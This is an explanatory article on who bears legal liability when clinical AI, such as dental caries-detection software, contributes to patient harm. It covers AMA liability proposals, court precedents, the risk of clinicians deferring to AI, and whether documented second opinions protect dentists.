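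*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses. A practice that signs a contract with such a clause without reading it could have to pay for the software company's mistake. The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

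*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the association went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Organisations that require clinicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. Medical Economics reported that the association's earlier AI principles also aimed to limit doctors' liability, in keeping with existing approaches to medical liability.

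The best argument for shielding doctors from liability is that they can't always check the information the AI used. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Doctors also seem to get more than their share of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

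Legal protection for clinicians who use AI as intended could encourage dentists to defer to it, by making it legally safer to follow the AI but no safer to override it. The protection would help a dentist who followed a wrong mark and drilled a healthy tooth, but it might not help one who overrode a correct mark, because the dentist's decision, not the product, would have caused the harm. A law could reduce this problem by protecting only clinicians who checked the recommendation with reasonable care, though courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

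Patients could also find it harder to get compensation. If the clinician is immune, the patient has to sue a software company and may have to show what went wrong inside its model. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, opaque systems make causation hard to establish. The AMA's insurance requirement would help only patients who win such a claim. Its proposals therefore work best together, and a legislature that granted the immunity without imposing the developers' duties would leave patients worse off.

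The parties that would take on more responsibility have their own interests. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The three-way division fits an employed dentist in a large chain that requires everyone to use the same software. It fits less well when a dentist owns a small practice, because that dentist chose the product, signed the contract and read the X-ray. The AMA represents physicians, so dentists would need to make sure that any new law covered dentists too.

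### What courts have decided so far

Courts have given clinicians little guidance. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability, even in radiology, where AI is well established. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case partly because there weren't enough real negligence cases involving medical AI. Most malpractice claims settle privately, according to the Penn State account, so the small number of judgments doesn't mean that disputes are rare.

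Lawsuits can also come years after a technology is introduced. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Dental claims could also be slow to appear because early decay may take years to cause damage that a patient notices.

A software contract can leave the clinician exposed to liability. In an Alabama wrongful-death lawsuit involving software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Dental software companies also tell dentists not to rely on their products alone for a diagnosis, so they could try the same defence. The Alabama case doesn't settle whether it would succeed in a dental case, particularly in another state.

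In 2020, before most of today's products existed, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found courts in the UK and Ireland reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees US courts moving towards holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. For now, a dentist would be unwise to assume that the software company will share the cost of a mistake.

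### Does a documented second opinion lower the risk?

A colleague's opinion bears directly on whether the dentist was in breach. If a second dentist looked at the tooth at the time and also advised against drilling, that is evidence that a reasonable dentist could have made the same decision. The evidence is more convincing if the colleague didn't know what the first dentist or the AI had found and the record shows this. An expert hired by the dentist's lawyer years later can give a similar opinion, but already knows the outcome and that there is a dispute.

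The *Nature Health* experiment gives this argument some indirect support, because participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had followed a more careful procedure. In that procedure, however, the same radiologist did both readings. A colleague's reading might protect the clinician more because it is independent. But it might offer less protection if jurors decide that two professionals ignored a correct warning.

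Agreement from a second source doesn't always help a clinician's defense. In the *NEJM AI* experiment, the radiologist gained no clear advantage when the AI had missed the same abnormality, unless participants also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality. Jurors may trust a human colleague more than software, but they may also want to know how good that colleague is at finding early decay.

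A second opinion can also weaken the dentist's legal position. If the colleague agrees with the AI and the dentist still overrides it, the record contains two warnings instead of one. The dentist then needs a specific reason for the override, such as a test result the colleague hadn't seen. This risk doesn't justify avoiding a second opinion that could help the patient.

Asking a colleague purely for legal protection is harder to justify. If the dentist will monitor an enamel lesion whatever the colleague thinks, an independent first reading and a planned follow-up already show that the dentist took the mark seriously. Before a root canal or an extraction, the dentist has a clinical reason to ask, and any legal protection is an added benefit. Researchers could measure that protection by repeating the brain-bleed experiment and adding a version in which a second radiologist reads the scan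 without seeing the AI's result.
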